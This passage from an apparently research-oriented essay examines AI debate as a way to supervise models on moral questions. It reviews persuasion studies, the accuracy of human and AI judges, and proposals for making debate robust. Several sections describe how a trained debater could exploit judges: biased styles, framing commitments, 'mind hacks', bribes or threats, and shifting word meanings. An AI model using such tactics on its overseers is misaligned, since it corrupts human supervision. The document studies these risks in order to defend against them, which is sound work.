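Changes in political opinion fade faster. In the British trials of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, they again asked 2,782 participants from the trials that compared AI with champion debaters and canvassers for their opinions, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When people who had discussed donations received another £1 and could give some of it away, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect.

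The table compares these results with two shorter ones. The chatbots with fixed moral principles are those of Lyu and colleagues. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people on whether a reflective conversation with an AI would raise their intellectual humility.

| Persuader | What changed | Delay | Effect, first and later | Share left |
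|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot arguing from moral rules | Aversion to causing harm | 2 weeks | *d* of 0.90, then 0.53 | 59% |
| Chatbot arguing from consequences | Weight given to outcomes | 2 weeks | *d* of 0.98, then 0.73 | 74% |
| AI leading a reflective conversation | Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | 0.19 scale points both times | About 100% |
| GPT-4o | Policy opinions | 1 month | – | 36% to 42% |
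| GPT-4 Turbo | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 16.8 points, no detectable loss | About 100% |
| Ethics class | Purchases containing meat | Up to 2 months | 7 points, no sign of a rebound | About 100% |
| Canvassers in Miami | Support for a law | From 6 weeks to 3 months | 0.36 scale points, then 0.30 | 83% |
| Expert and lay humans | Policy opinions | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points, then 0.4 | 5% |
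| Several AI models | Policy opinions | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points, then 1.9 | 14% |
| AI fundraiser | Donations | 4.5 months | 21.3 pence, then none detectable | – |

The policy results do not fit a constant rate of decay. If 36% to 42% of an effect is left after a month, a constant rate would halve it about every three weeks and leave almost nothing after ten months, but 14% of the AI's effect remained. Either most of a change fades quickly and a small part lasts, or the newer models produced more durable changes than GPT-4o did.

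The AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little time to examine its claims. If so, under the theory of effortful thought, its effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of this in the long follow-up.

### Facts and values

Belief in debunked conspiracy theories stayed down for two months, while policy opinions lost more than half their movement in one. One explanation is that a fact can settle a factual question for good. If a man believes in a plot because of a photograph and learns that the photograph is fake, he no longer has that reason to believe, and he will find the same correction in other sources. Arguments for a policy don't refute the arguments against it, and people will hear those again.

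*Just the Facts* (2026) supports part of this explanation. The debunking effect held up when the researchers disclosed the AI's aim, halved the length of its replies or replaced the conversation with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. But the paper's main results concern how much people changed their minds, not how long the change lasted.

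A change in moral values could fade or last. A judge who abandons the age limit because of new survival figures has a specific fact to remember, like the man with the photograph. A judge who comes to care less about older patients has no such fact, which suggests that the change would fade. But if the new value starts to guide other judgments, each of them becomes a reason to keep it. The two-week results on moral dilemmas don't show which happens, partly because people may have remembered their earlier answers. The Miami trial, which changed how people felt about a whole group, is better evidence that something close to a value can shift for months.

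### People who don't come back

Follow-ups can exaggerate how long a change lasts if the people who return differ from those who don't. If a share *q* of participants drop out and have gone back to their old opinions, an effect of *E* among those who return is an effect of (1 − *q*) × *E* overall. In Miami, 385 of the 501 people who came to the door answered the three-month survey. If the other 116 had all gone back to their old opinions, a lasting effect of 10 points among those who answered would be 7.7 points overall.

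Costello and colleagues made the same pessimistic assumption about the 14% of participants who missed their follow-ups, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. Dropout looks like a bigger problem in the Kirk experiment, where there was some evidence that whether people returned was related to the conversation they were given and to what they believed after it.

Most trials have no follow-up. *Talk2AI* (2026), which collected four weeks of repeated conversations between people and four models, notes that existing studies often measure attitudes only right after a single exchange. Almost no trials follow participants for more than a few months. Broockman, one of the two political scientists who ran the Miami trial, told Inverse, "We don't have data beyond three months."

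### Do bad arguments fade faster?

None of these studies tested whether the effects of unsound arguments fade sooner than those of sound ones, which is the most useful thing to know for debate. If they do, developers could ask judges for their verdict again a month later and count only the second answer.

Researchers could do so with one persuader and two questions about ventilators, one factual (how often older patients recover) and one moral (whether age should count). They would randomly give each person a sound or a flawed argument, with or without an opponent's reply, and ask for the person's view again only once, after a week, a month or a year. A single follow-up would prevent people from repeating an earlier follow-up answer. It should include new cases, such as two middle-aged patients, to test whether a general standard had changed. Researchers should also pay participants enough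 that nearly everyone returns.

Researchers could use misleading arguments made only of true statements, or moral arguments that participants had called irrelevant beforehand, since it would be unethical to leave people with false medical beliefs for a year. If the effects of these arguments faded within weeks while those of sound arguments lasted, a delay before the verdict would filter out much of the manipulation. If both faded equally, waiting would remove as much insight as error. If the effects of the flawed arguments lasted longer, a later verdict would be less trustworthy than the first.

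## How human judges of AI debates perform

Most people in the persuasion trials heard only one side. Experiments with human judges suggest that adding an opponent helps people find the right answer, but that a debater can still win votes through style alone.

### Two sides against one adviser

Carro and colleagues found that judges who read debates on unfamiliar scientific topics became more accurate, going from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would score 50%. They also tested a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was right half the time, and answered the judge's questions. The adviser did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the judges who read debates started lower, it is fairer to compare the final scores, which differ by about 9 points.

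*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already disagreed. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and experts had checked the claims against scientific papers. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against each claim over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When judges consulted a single adviser instead, their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

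Among judges with mainstream beliefs, the opponent helped mainly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. These judges corrected 43% of their wrong answers after a debate and 42% after talking to a single adviser. But they abandoned only 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after talking to a single adviser. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

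Debates corrected judges' wrong answers more often than they changed right answers to wrong ones, which is some evidence of selective resistance. Judges who were more confident before the debate were not more selective.

| Confidence before the debate | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40 out of 100) | 11.8% | 61.5% |
| Moderate (40 to 70) | 20.2% | 50.0% |
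| Strong (70 to 100) | 13.1% | 33.3% |

Confident judges gave up right answers about as often as unsure ones did, but they corrected fewer of their wrong answers. The low-confidence row covers only about 30 debates, so the pattern is tentative. Moral conviction is different from confidence, but if it works similarly, judges with strong moral views would be harder to correct and no harder to mislead.

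Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate verdicts from human judges. When they kept only verdicts given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, although this discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. When they combined several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

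Voting cannot remove systematic errors, however, so it does much less against a debater whose methods push most judges the same way.

### Changing only the style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can gain votes without better evidence. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both could use only facts from the story. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and named the guilty person, earning a 50-cent bonus if correct.

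In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in a style meant to exploit a known bias. The rewritten speeches were longer, sounded more technical, contained faulty reasoning, or relied on whatever the judge had heard first. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

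The 8.6 points are the shift from a neutral debate, so moving the style from one side to the other would change the result by twice as much, about 17 points. By the logic of the invariance test, at least 17% of judges would then name a different culprit depending on which side used the style. This estimate assumes that style is wholly irrelevant, which is not quite true because the longer versions also included an extra supporting reason.

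Two features of the experiment make the result hard to apply to real debates:

- *Liu and colleagues screened the debates.* They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the chosen side and moved none away. The same styles would probably do less without this screening. But a debater trained to win would select its arguments too, from far more drafts.
- *The opponent never answered the new version.* The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's as they were. A real opponent could have pointed out a logical mistake or translated the jargon, so the experiment may overstate how well such styles work.

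Some evidence suggests that pointing out the biased style to judges would help them resist it. After giving their verdicts, 30% of judges correctly identified which side had used a biased style. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. However, this may be because judges were more likely to call a side biased if they had already rejected it.

Speaking order may also matter. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that debater spoke second, so they picked the first speaker about 60% of the time in both cases. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an order effect, but no story appeared in both orders, so the first speaker in these four stories may just have had the easier case.

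If a style of arguing helps both sides equally, judges' average accuracy won't necessarily fall, but training would still reward that style, even if it made debates less informative.

### When judges know what the AI thinks

In these debates, the judges did not know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied judges who did know, and who had learned that the AI was usually but not always right.

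In the first experiment, 192 people answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They could talk to a model whose first answer was right on three of the four. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69% of the time, but the difference was not reliable. Someone who accepted all of the model's first answers would have scored 75%.

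Recchia and colleagues found that reading both arguments helped in the cases where the model was wrong, which are the cases for which people need a judge. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after seeing an AI's answer. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. After their research, both groups became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

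Neither experiment was a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues warn that the results provide little evidence about better methods of supervision. Still, the results weaken the hope that extra time alone will protect a judge. A person who expects a particular answer may spend that time confirming it. On a moral question, the expectation could come from the judge's own first verdict as easily as from the AI.

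### Why AI models stand in for people

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can supply. Liu and colleagues paid each judge $4.50 for one verdict that took about 15 minutes. At that rate, a million verdicts would cost $4.5 million and take 250,000 hours. The experiments by Carro and colleagues used 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from AI models.

Kenton and colleagues add that an older model would be a natural judge for training a newer one. In their mathematics experiments, the judge's verdicts became steadily less accurate when a single model was trained against it, because the model learned what the judge would wrongly accept. When a critic argued against the model, the verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

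Outside mathematics, debate does not always help an AI judge. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges without assigning them beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

An accurate AI judge may also be a poor model of a human one. In the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o judged 69.8% of the debated claims correctly, almost the same as the human judges, but it gave the same verdict as the human judge only 67.9% of the time. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed about 58% of the time, so they shared some mistakes but far from all. GPT-4o judged 78.5% of the claims correctly, better than people did, when it played characters with the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs and the debaters knew who those characters were.

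A model's disagreement with people about facts can be an advantage if the model is right more often, but developers cannot treat a disagreement about values as the person's mistake, because they want to know what people would endorse.

### How stable a stand-in's moral verdicts are

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether models give consistent moral verdicts. They collected 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault in the original and in rewritten versions. The table shows how often a change altered the verdict.

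| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 4% to 13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain itself before its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |

Trivial edits changed verdicts no more than asking the same question again did. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed them much more, moving them away from blaming one person and towards blaming everyone or nobody. A debater trained against such a judge could learn to win by choosing the point of view from which events are told.

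Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three prompt formats, one of which let the model answer freely. When developers train on mathematics, they can test which prompt makes the judge right most often and use that one. They have no such test for moral questions, so their choice of prompt would partly determine which moral views the training rewards.

Models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the prompt format changed. All of these models are old by current standards, and newer ones may be more consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also did not show the rewritten stories to people, who might be just as sensitive to changes in point of view.

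Developers could check a model that stands in for human judges by having people judge some of the same debates. Agreement on a random sample would not be enough, because training will push a debater toward arguments on which the model and people differ. The checks should therefore focus on the arguments that win most often.

### Debates without an answer key

All the experiments with human judges described here used questions with known answers. A judge who accuses the wrong suspect has made a factual mistake, whatever their values. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error in human supervision, but these experiments could not detect any.

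The effects of style probably extend to moral debates, since long speeches and technical language can support any position. They could be smaller there, because people have firmer views about right and wrong than about a detective story they have just read. They could also be larger, because a judge deciding whether age should count has no physical evidence to rely on. Of the judges who explained their verdicts to Liu and colleagues, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

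Two studies deal more directly with values. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 people from university debate teams rated human and AI debates without knowing which was which. They gave the AI debates high marks for stating values clearly, with GPT-5.4 averaging 6.0 out of 7. But in direct comparisons, they judged the human debate better focused on a central value 74% of the time. The study did not measure whether the debates changed the judges' own values.

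In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) staged debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with an AI judge. They first recorded which side each debater took before any debate. They then told the debater that the judge had the opposite outlook and let it choose a side. The debaters tended to choose the side that matched the judge's outlook.

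The debaters won more often when they argued for the view they had expressed beforehand, but a different AI rated their arguments against that view as better written. When the debaters spoke in turn, the second speaker had an advantage, whereas Liu and colleagues reported the reverse for people. An experiment on values therefore has to assign the sides and vary the speaking order, or it will confuse the appeal of a position with the defender's skill and place in the order.

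### A debate experiment on values

Such an experiment could extend the symmetry test with unequal debaters by letting the judges reconsider long afterwards. It would have five steps:

1. *Record the judges' starting views.* A few weeks beforehand, judges state their general standards and their verdicts on several cases, including whether younger patients should have priority for ventilators.
2. *Set three kinds of question.* One is factual, such as how often older patients survive on a ventilator. One is a moral question on which nearly everyone agrees, and one is a contested moral question such as the age rule.
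3. *Assign the debaters at random.* The stronger debater picks the best of 1,000 drafts using a model of the judge, and the weaker one uses its first draft. A coin toss decides which side the stronger debater defends, and another decides who speaks first. Each debater replies to what the other has actually written.
4. *Ask for a verdict.* Judges also mark which of the debaters' claims they accept.
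5. *Ask again a month later.* A random half of the judges first learn how the debaters chose their arguments and read the best replies from both sides. The other half simply answer again. Everyone also judges a new case, such as two middle-aged patients.

Some judges would see two equally strong debaters, to test whether one position is easier to defend. Others would only reread the case, which would show how much verdicts change without a debate.

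The main result would be the share of judges who approve the age rule when the stronger debater defends it, minus the share who approve it when the stronger debater attacks it. If the figures are 65% and 35%, the debaters' difference in skill shifts approval by 30 percentage points. The table shows how to interpret some possible results among judges who learned how the debaters chose their arguments.

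| Gap after the debate | Gap a month later | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | The stronger debater had little advantage |
| 30 points | 5 points | Judges took back most of what skill had won |
| 30 points | 30 points | Judges kept whichever view the coin toss had favoured |

In the second case, comparison with the judges who answered again without any explanation would show whether the other judges had reconsidered or the effect had faded. In the third case, developers could learn little from the verdicts about what the judges had valued beforehand, even if none of the changes in their values counts as an error.

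The claims that judges accept would separate good judgment from stubbornness. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal on LessWrong, recommends treating each claim in a debate as a small test. If a judge accepts a share *H* of the true claims and a share *F* of the false ones, the usual measure of how well the judge tells them apart is

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A trusting judge who accepts 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones has a *d*′ of about 1.1. A stubborn judge who accepts 60% and 20% has exactly the same score. The measure works only for factual claims, though moral debates contain many of those.

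The study would need more judges than any human experiment so far. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap takes about 390 judges for each of the stronger debater's two positions. If each judge saw one debate, the three kinds of question would require over 2,300 people, not counting comparison groups and dropouts. Detecting a 5-point gap would take four times as many.

Researchers could not wait a month on every question. For cases such as refusing ventilators to patients of one religion, research ethics would require the explanation and the second verdict on the same day.

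The same debates could also test AI stand-ins for human judges. Researchers would show each debate to an AI judge and compare how much the stronger debater gained with the AI and with people. An AI judge could match most human verdicts and still fail this test if it is persuaded by arguments that people reject.

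## What debate can deliver with exploitable or resistant judges

Debate can fail on a moral question in two opposite ways. If a debater can exploit the judge, training rewards it for doing so. If no argument can move the judge, both debaters learn to repeat what the judge already thinks, and developers learn nothing they couldn't have learned by asking the judge directly.

### Short statements and an alert opponent

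The original debate proposal considered the worst kind of exploit, a "mind hack" in which an AI talks a person into doing something dangerous. Irving and colleagues thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this, so they suggested keeping statements short enough that a hack would need many of them. The opponent would then get a turn before the hack was complete and could win by pointing out the attempt.

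Short statements also limit more ordinary kinds of influence. The AI that beat champion debaters did no better than coached ones once researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. But a moral exploit may need neither length nor false claims. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) considers debates in which the debaters first ask judges about their preferences, and warns that a debater could get a judge to commit to a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's interests or wider moral norms. In the ventilator case, a debater might ask whether hospitals should save as many years of life as they can. A judge who says yes has already accepted most of the argument for the age rule.

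The opponent's warning may also fail. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw. A debater who has already persuaded the judge to distrust the opponent can make the warning sound like a trick. Debaters could also try bribes or threats. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), the judge only has to believe them, even if the AI could never carry them out.

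Irving and colleagues hoped that developers would notice early hacks, for example because a debater suddenly started winning every time it spoke first. Noticing a hack would be too late if the first successful one did the damage. Hacks would also be harder to notice on moral questions, because a debater that wins by describing a child's birthday party has the same record of wins as one that wins with the better case.

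### A threshold for judges

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias could reach unbiased verdicts. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look could rely on an honest debater to find them. But a judge who welcomes arguments that support a bias would give even more biased verdicts, because the debaters would supply better arguments for it.

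If this is right, debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of judges below it. Irving and Askell call the model an intuition and give two ways it could fail. Debate might do little good or harm for a wide range of judges. Or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even very good judges fall below it on many of them.

The second possibility matters most here. Someone may judge medical statistics well and still accept any argument about fairness that flatters their own age group. That person would pass a test on factual questions despite being below the threshold on moral ones.

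### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

A different approach is to try to design debates that work despite judges' weaknesses. Theorists think of a debate as a shortcut through an enormous calculation that would follow every line of argument and counterargument to its end and ask a person a simple question there. A debate follows only one of these lines. But even the full calculation can go wrong if people answer the simple questions wrongly.

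A proposal from 2025 assumes that people answer at most a fraction *e* of these questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, the proposer, defends a claim, and the opponent attacks it under an extra rule:

1. The opponent chooses a set of questions on which it may replace the judge's answers with its own.
2. This set may contain at most a fraction *e* of all the questions.
3. The proposer wins only if the argument still succeeds after these replacements.

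Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and *e* is 1%, so the opponent can overrule ten answers. The opponent will defeat a claim that depends on a single answer by overruling that answer, but a claim will win if it has eleven separate lines of support, each sufficient alone and resting on a different answer. The judge is wrong about at most ten questions, so at least one of the eleven lines must be sound.

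Because the opponent could not write out a list covering every possible question, developers could save a frozen copy of it before the debate begins and ask the copy, for each question, whether it would overrule the judge. They would reset the copy each time and test it on sample questions to make sure it did not overrule the judge on too many. This would work only if the frozen copy had already planned much of its strategy, which could be very difficult.

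The rule also defeats true claims that have too little independent support. The claim that a hospital may not refuse patients of one religion has many independent arguments behind it, from fairness, medical ethics, law and the consequences for public trust. But the case against the age rule may rest on one basic judgment, that every life has an equal claim to rescue, and an opponent could overrule that judgment even if it was correct.

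### One per cent of which questions?

The guarantee depends on which questions reach the judge. A judge may be wrong about only 1% of the questions that come up in ordinary life, but the debaters choose which questions the judge sees. If training rewards them for finding questions that the judge gets wrong, those questions will come up far more often.

If each question in the bad 1% is *k* times as likely to come up in a debate as each of the others, the judge's error rate in debates is

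*k* × *e* / (*k* × *e* + 1 − *e*).

| How much more often bad questions come up | Judge's error rate in debates |
|---|---|
| Equally often | 1% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 50% |
| 1,000 times | 91% |

The judge could be wrong about half the questions that come up in debates, so letting the opponent overrule the judge on 1% of them would give little protection. Developers could instead set the limit at 1% of ordinary questions. The opponent could then overrule every answer the judge gets wrong, but also many that the judge gets right. Questions about ventilators and age make up far less than 1% of ordinary questions, so the opponent could overrule the judge on all of them, and no claim about the age rule could ever win.

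This problem is worse if, as Dai suggests, human judgment is sensible only in a small region around ordinary life. A low error rate in that region would then be little help in predicting how often the judge would be wrong about the questions that trained debaters would ask. Developers can identify those questions by reading the debates, but they have no comparable list of ordinary questions, and they would still have to measure how often the judge is wrong about each kind.

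Calculating *e* requires knowing the right answers, which nobody has for moral questions. Developers could estimate it by asking larger teams with more expertise and time, but those teams may share the judge's blind spots. Another suggestion is to raise *e* until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it slightly. This makes debate as cautious as it can be while remaining useful, but that may not be cautious enough.

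### A safety case that leaves values out

The most detailed plan for relying on debate excludes moral questions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre, which the company resets regularly. The argument makes four claims:

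1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that fraction from growing.
4. The AI cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Human judgment matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to cancel out during training, so they worry about systematic error, such as arguments that exploit people's biases or emotions. They limit the AI to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research that don't involve value judgments. They expect moral and emotional bias to matter less in this field, but still consider getting good human input one of the hardest parts of the plan.

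The fourth claim would also be hard to defend for moral questions. A research AI that makes occasional, unrelated mistakes may do little harm, because sabotage would take many bad actions. But a single wrong verdict on the age rule would affect every patient to whom hospitals applied it, so it could do as much harm as thousands of separate errors.

The plan relies on a form of debate that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduces. In ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can offer a long argument with a flaw too hard for either side to find. In prover-estimator debate, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each one is. The rewards are meant to make arguments with such hidden flaws lose. The method gives a final answer only when small changes in the estimated probabilities would not change that answer.

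That is safe, but it could rule out many of the moral questions people most want help with. If the reasons for and against the age rule are nearly balanced, a slight change in the weight of one reason will reverse the verdict.

Breaking a moral question into pieces gives debaters another way to manipulate the judge. Buhl and colleagues note that a debater could give the same word different meanings in different parts of an argument. "Equal treatment" might mean an equal chance of a ventilator in one part and an equal number of years of life in another. A judge who sees only one part would not notice the switch. Some forms of debate catch this by punishing inconsistent answers, but the newer form does not.

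There is a limit to how much better rules can improve debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a method with worst-case guarantees and proves that improving on it would require further assumptions about the structure of human judgments. A debate can also influence the judge in other ways even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can choose among honest winning arguments those that also serve another aim.

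### When arguments cannot move the judge

Irving and colleagues asked whether people can be convinced to give up mistaken moral sentiments. If they can't, a debater gains nothing by finding a better argument than the one the judge already believes. Training would teach both debaters to predict the judge's first opinion and agree with it, and the AI would end up with the judge's prejudices as well as their considered values.

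This result may satisfy someone who treats a person's current values as the standard, but it loses debate's main benefit, which is reaching answers the judge could not have reached alone.

A judge who is stubborn about a value may still accept new figures on how often older patients survive, so debate could improve verdicts that depend on those figures. Debate would fail if the judge also rejected the figures because they favoured the other side. Irving and colleagues call the general tendency belief bias, meaning that people judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

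One way to test whether judges are stubborn is to use questions where people who answer alone tend to be biased, and check whether the bias shrinks as the debate gets longer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a way to do this without knowing the right answers. In one experiment, researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to American employers and found that otherwise identical applications got different response rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should not matter. If judges treated the two names more alike after a debate, the debate would have corrected a moral error, but a wider gap would mean that the debaters had given them better excuses for treating the names differently.

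### Corrections and new mistakes

A toy model can represent both kinds of judge. Its numbers are only an illustration. Let *w* be the probability that a judge starts out wrong. If so, sound arguments correct the judge with probability *s*. If the judge starts out right, unsound arguments cause a mistake with probability *u*. The probability of a wrong verdict after the debate is then

*w* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *w*) × *u*.

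Debate therefore helps only if it corrects more mistakes than it creates:

*w* × *s* > (1 − *w*) × *u*.

Suppose *w* is 0.2, *s* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.1. Out of 100 judges, 20 start out wrong, and debate corrects ten of them. It also misleads eight of the 80 who were right. Eighteen are wrong at the end, so debate helps slightly. The table shows what happens when judges become more resistant or debaters get better at misleading them.

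| Judge | *s* | *u* | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Resists all arguments twice as well | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Ignores all arguments | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Resists only unsound arguments twice as well | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Resists only sound arguments twice as well | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Faces debaters twice as good at misleading | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

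Resisting all arguments equally makes the effect of debate smaller but cannot turn harm into benefit. It halves the small gain in the original example, and it would also halve the damage if debate were making verdicts worse. Only selective resistance makes debate more useful. If moral conviction works like the equal resistance in the second row, it protects a judge from manipulation but also blocks an equal share of the insight.

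The last row shows the danger of stronger debaters. A superhuman debater should be better at both correcting and misleading judges, so *s* would probably rise along with *u*. But if exploits have a heavy tail, *u* could keep rising after *s* levels off.

The condition also gives a threshold like the one Irving and Askell had in mind. Debate helps when

*s* / *u* > (1 − *w*) / *w*.

For debate to reduce errors, sound arguments need a larger advantage over unsound ones on questions that people already judge well. If judges start out wrong half the time, sound arguments only have to work more often than unsound ones. If judges start out wrong 20% of the time, sound arguments have to work more than four times as often, and at 5%, more than 19 times as often. With the original *s* and *u*, a debate on a question that 5% of judges get wrong would raise the error rate to 12%.

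Unsound arguments probably also fail more often on clear questions. Few people would be persuaded to let a hospital refuse patients of one religion, so *u* should be far below 0.1 on that question. But even a small *u* matters when nearly everyone starts out right, because debate then has few mistakes to correct.

### Estimates from factual debates

Experiments on factual questions give rough values for *s* and *u*. In Carro and colleagues' debates, 54 of the 92 judges started out wrong and 19 switched to the right answer, so *s* was about 35%. Of the 38 who started out right, four switched to the wrong answer, so *u* was about 11%.

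With a single adviser, 16 of 39 mistaken judges corrected themselves (*s* is about 41%), and 18 of 41 who had been right changed to the wrong answer (*u* is about 44%). Adding an opponent seems to have cut *u* by three-quarters while hardly lowering *s*. The groups are small, but the debates about COVID-19 showed the same pattern among judges with mainstream beliefs. Selective resistance may therefore come largely from the opponent, so a judge who has little of their own might still do well in a debate.

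At these rates, debate would help only on questions that more than about 23% of judges get wrong. This figure is uncertain because it depends on four judges who changed from right to wrong. It also comes from debaters who argued for assigned positions and had not trained against these judges. Carro and colleagues note that such results describe average debates rather than the worst ones a debater could find.

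Calculating *s* and *u* for moral questions requires first deciding which verdicts are wrong. Developers could count a verdict as wrong if the judge would reject it on full and calm reflection, but they can only approximate that standard. If they use the judge's current values as the standard instead, pure value judgments cannot start out wrong, so *w* is 0 and debate has nothing to correct.

### Panels of judges

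Adding judges is the simplest remedy. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if judges vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as judges are added. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that the reverse is also true. If each judge is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority much less reliable. The table shows how often a majority would choose a particular answer.

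| Chance that one judge gives the answer | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 58% | 71% | 95% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% |

If a trick leads 40% of judges to the wrong answer, a large panel will nearly always still reach the right answer, but if the trick works on 60%, the panel will nearly always be wrong. Panels therefore protect well against weak exploits on questions where most people start out right.

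Large panels that decide by majority vote magnify small biases when opinion is evenly divided. A debater who shifts opinion on the age rule by 5 points on a 100-point scale might raise support among judges from 50% to 58%. A single judge would then approve the rule only slightly more often, but a majority of a 101-judge panel would approve it 95% of the time.

Developers can avoid this magnification by rewarding debaters in proportion to their share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did with eight votes from an AI judge. Swaying 8% of the judges would then raise a debater's reward only slightly. But training would still favour debaters who could do it, so proportional rewards slow the search for exploits but don't stop it.

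A panel also works better if its members make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested this with AI judges that discussed each debate. Panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five different models and playing people of different backgrounds, increased their accuracy from 58% to 64% during the discussion. Panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. In those panels, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

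Choosing a diverse panel is harder for moral questions, because people differ in their values as well as in their mistakes. Adding older people to a panel might correct a bias against older patients or add one in their favour. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and contested values as separate obstacles to supervising AI. Voting can reduce random or opposing mistakes, but when panel members hold different values, the result depends mostly on who was on the panel.

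### Better judges and more time

Developers could also look for better judges. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares such judges to "superforecasters", amateurs who for years predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions for a year or more. Irving and Askell hope that a similar programme could find or train "superjudges".

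The forecasting researchers could identify the best forecasters by waiting to see what happened, but there is no such test for moral questions. Developers could choose judges who do well on factual debates, but they don't know whether that ability carries over to moral ones. They could choose people whose moral verdicts match those of experts, but this would select for the experts' values. Expertise is also an unreliable substitute for a test, since the order in which trolley cases were presented swayed professional philosophers as much as other academics.

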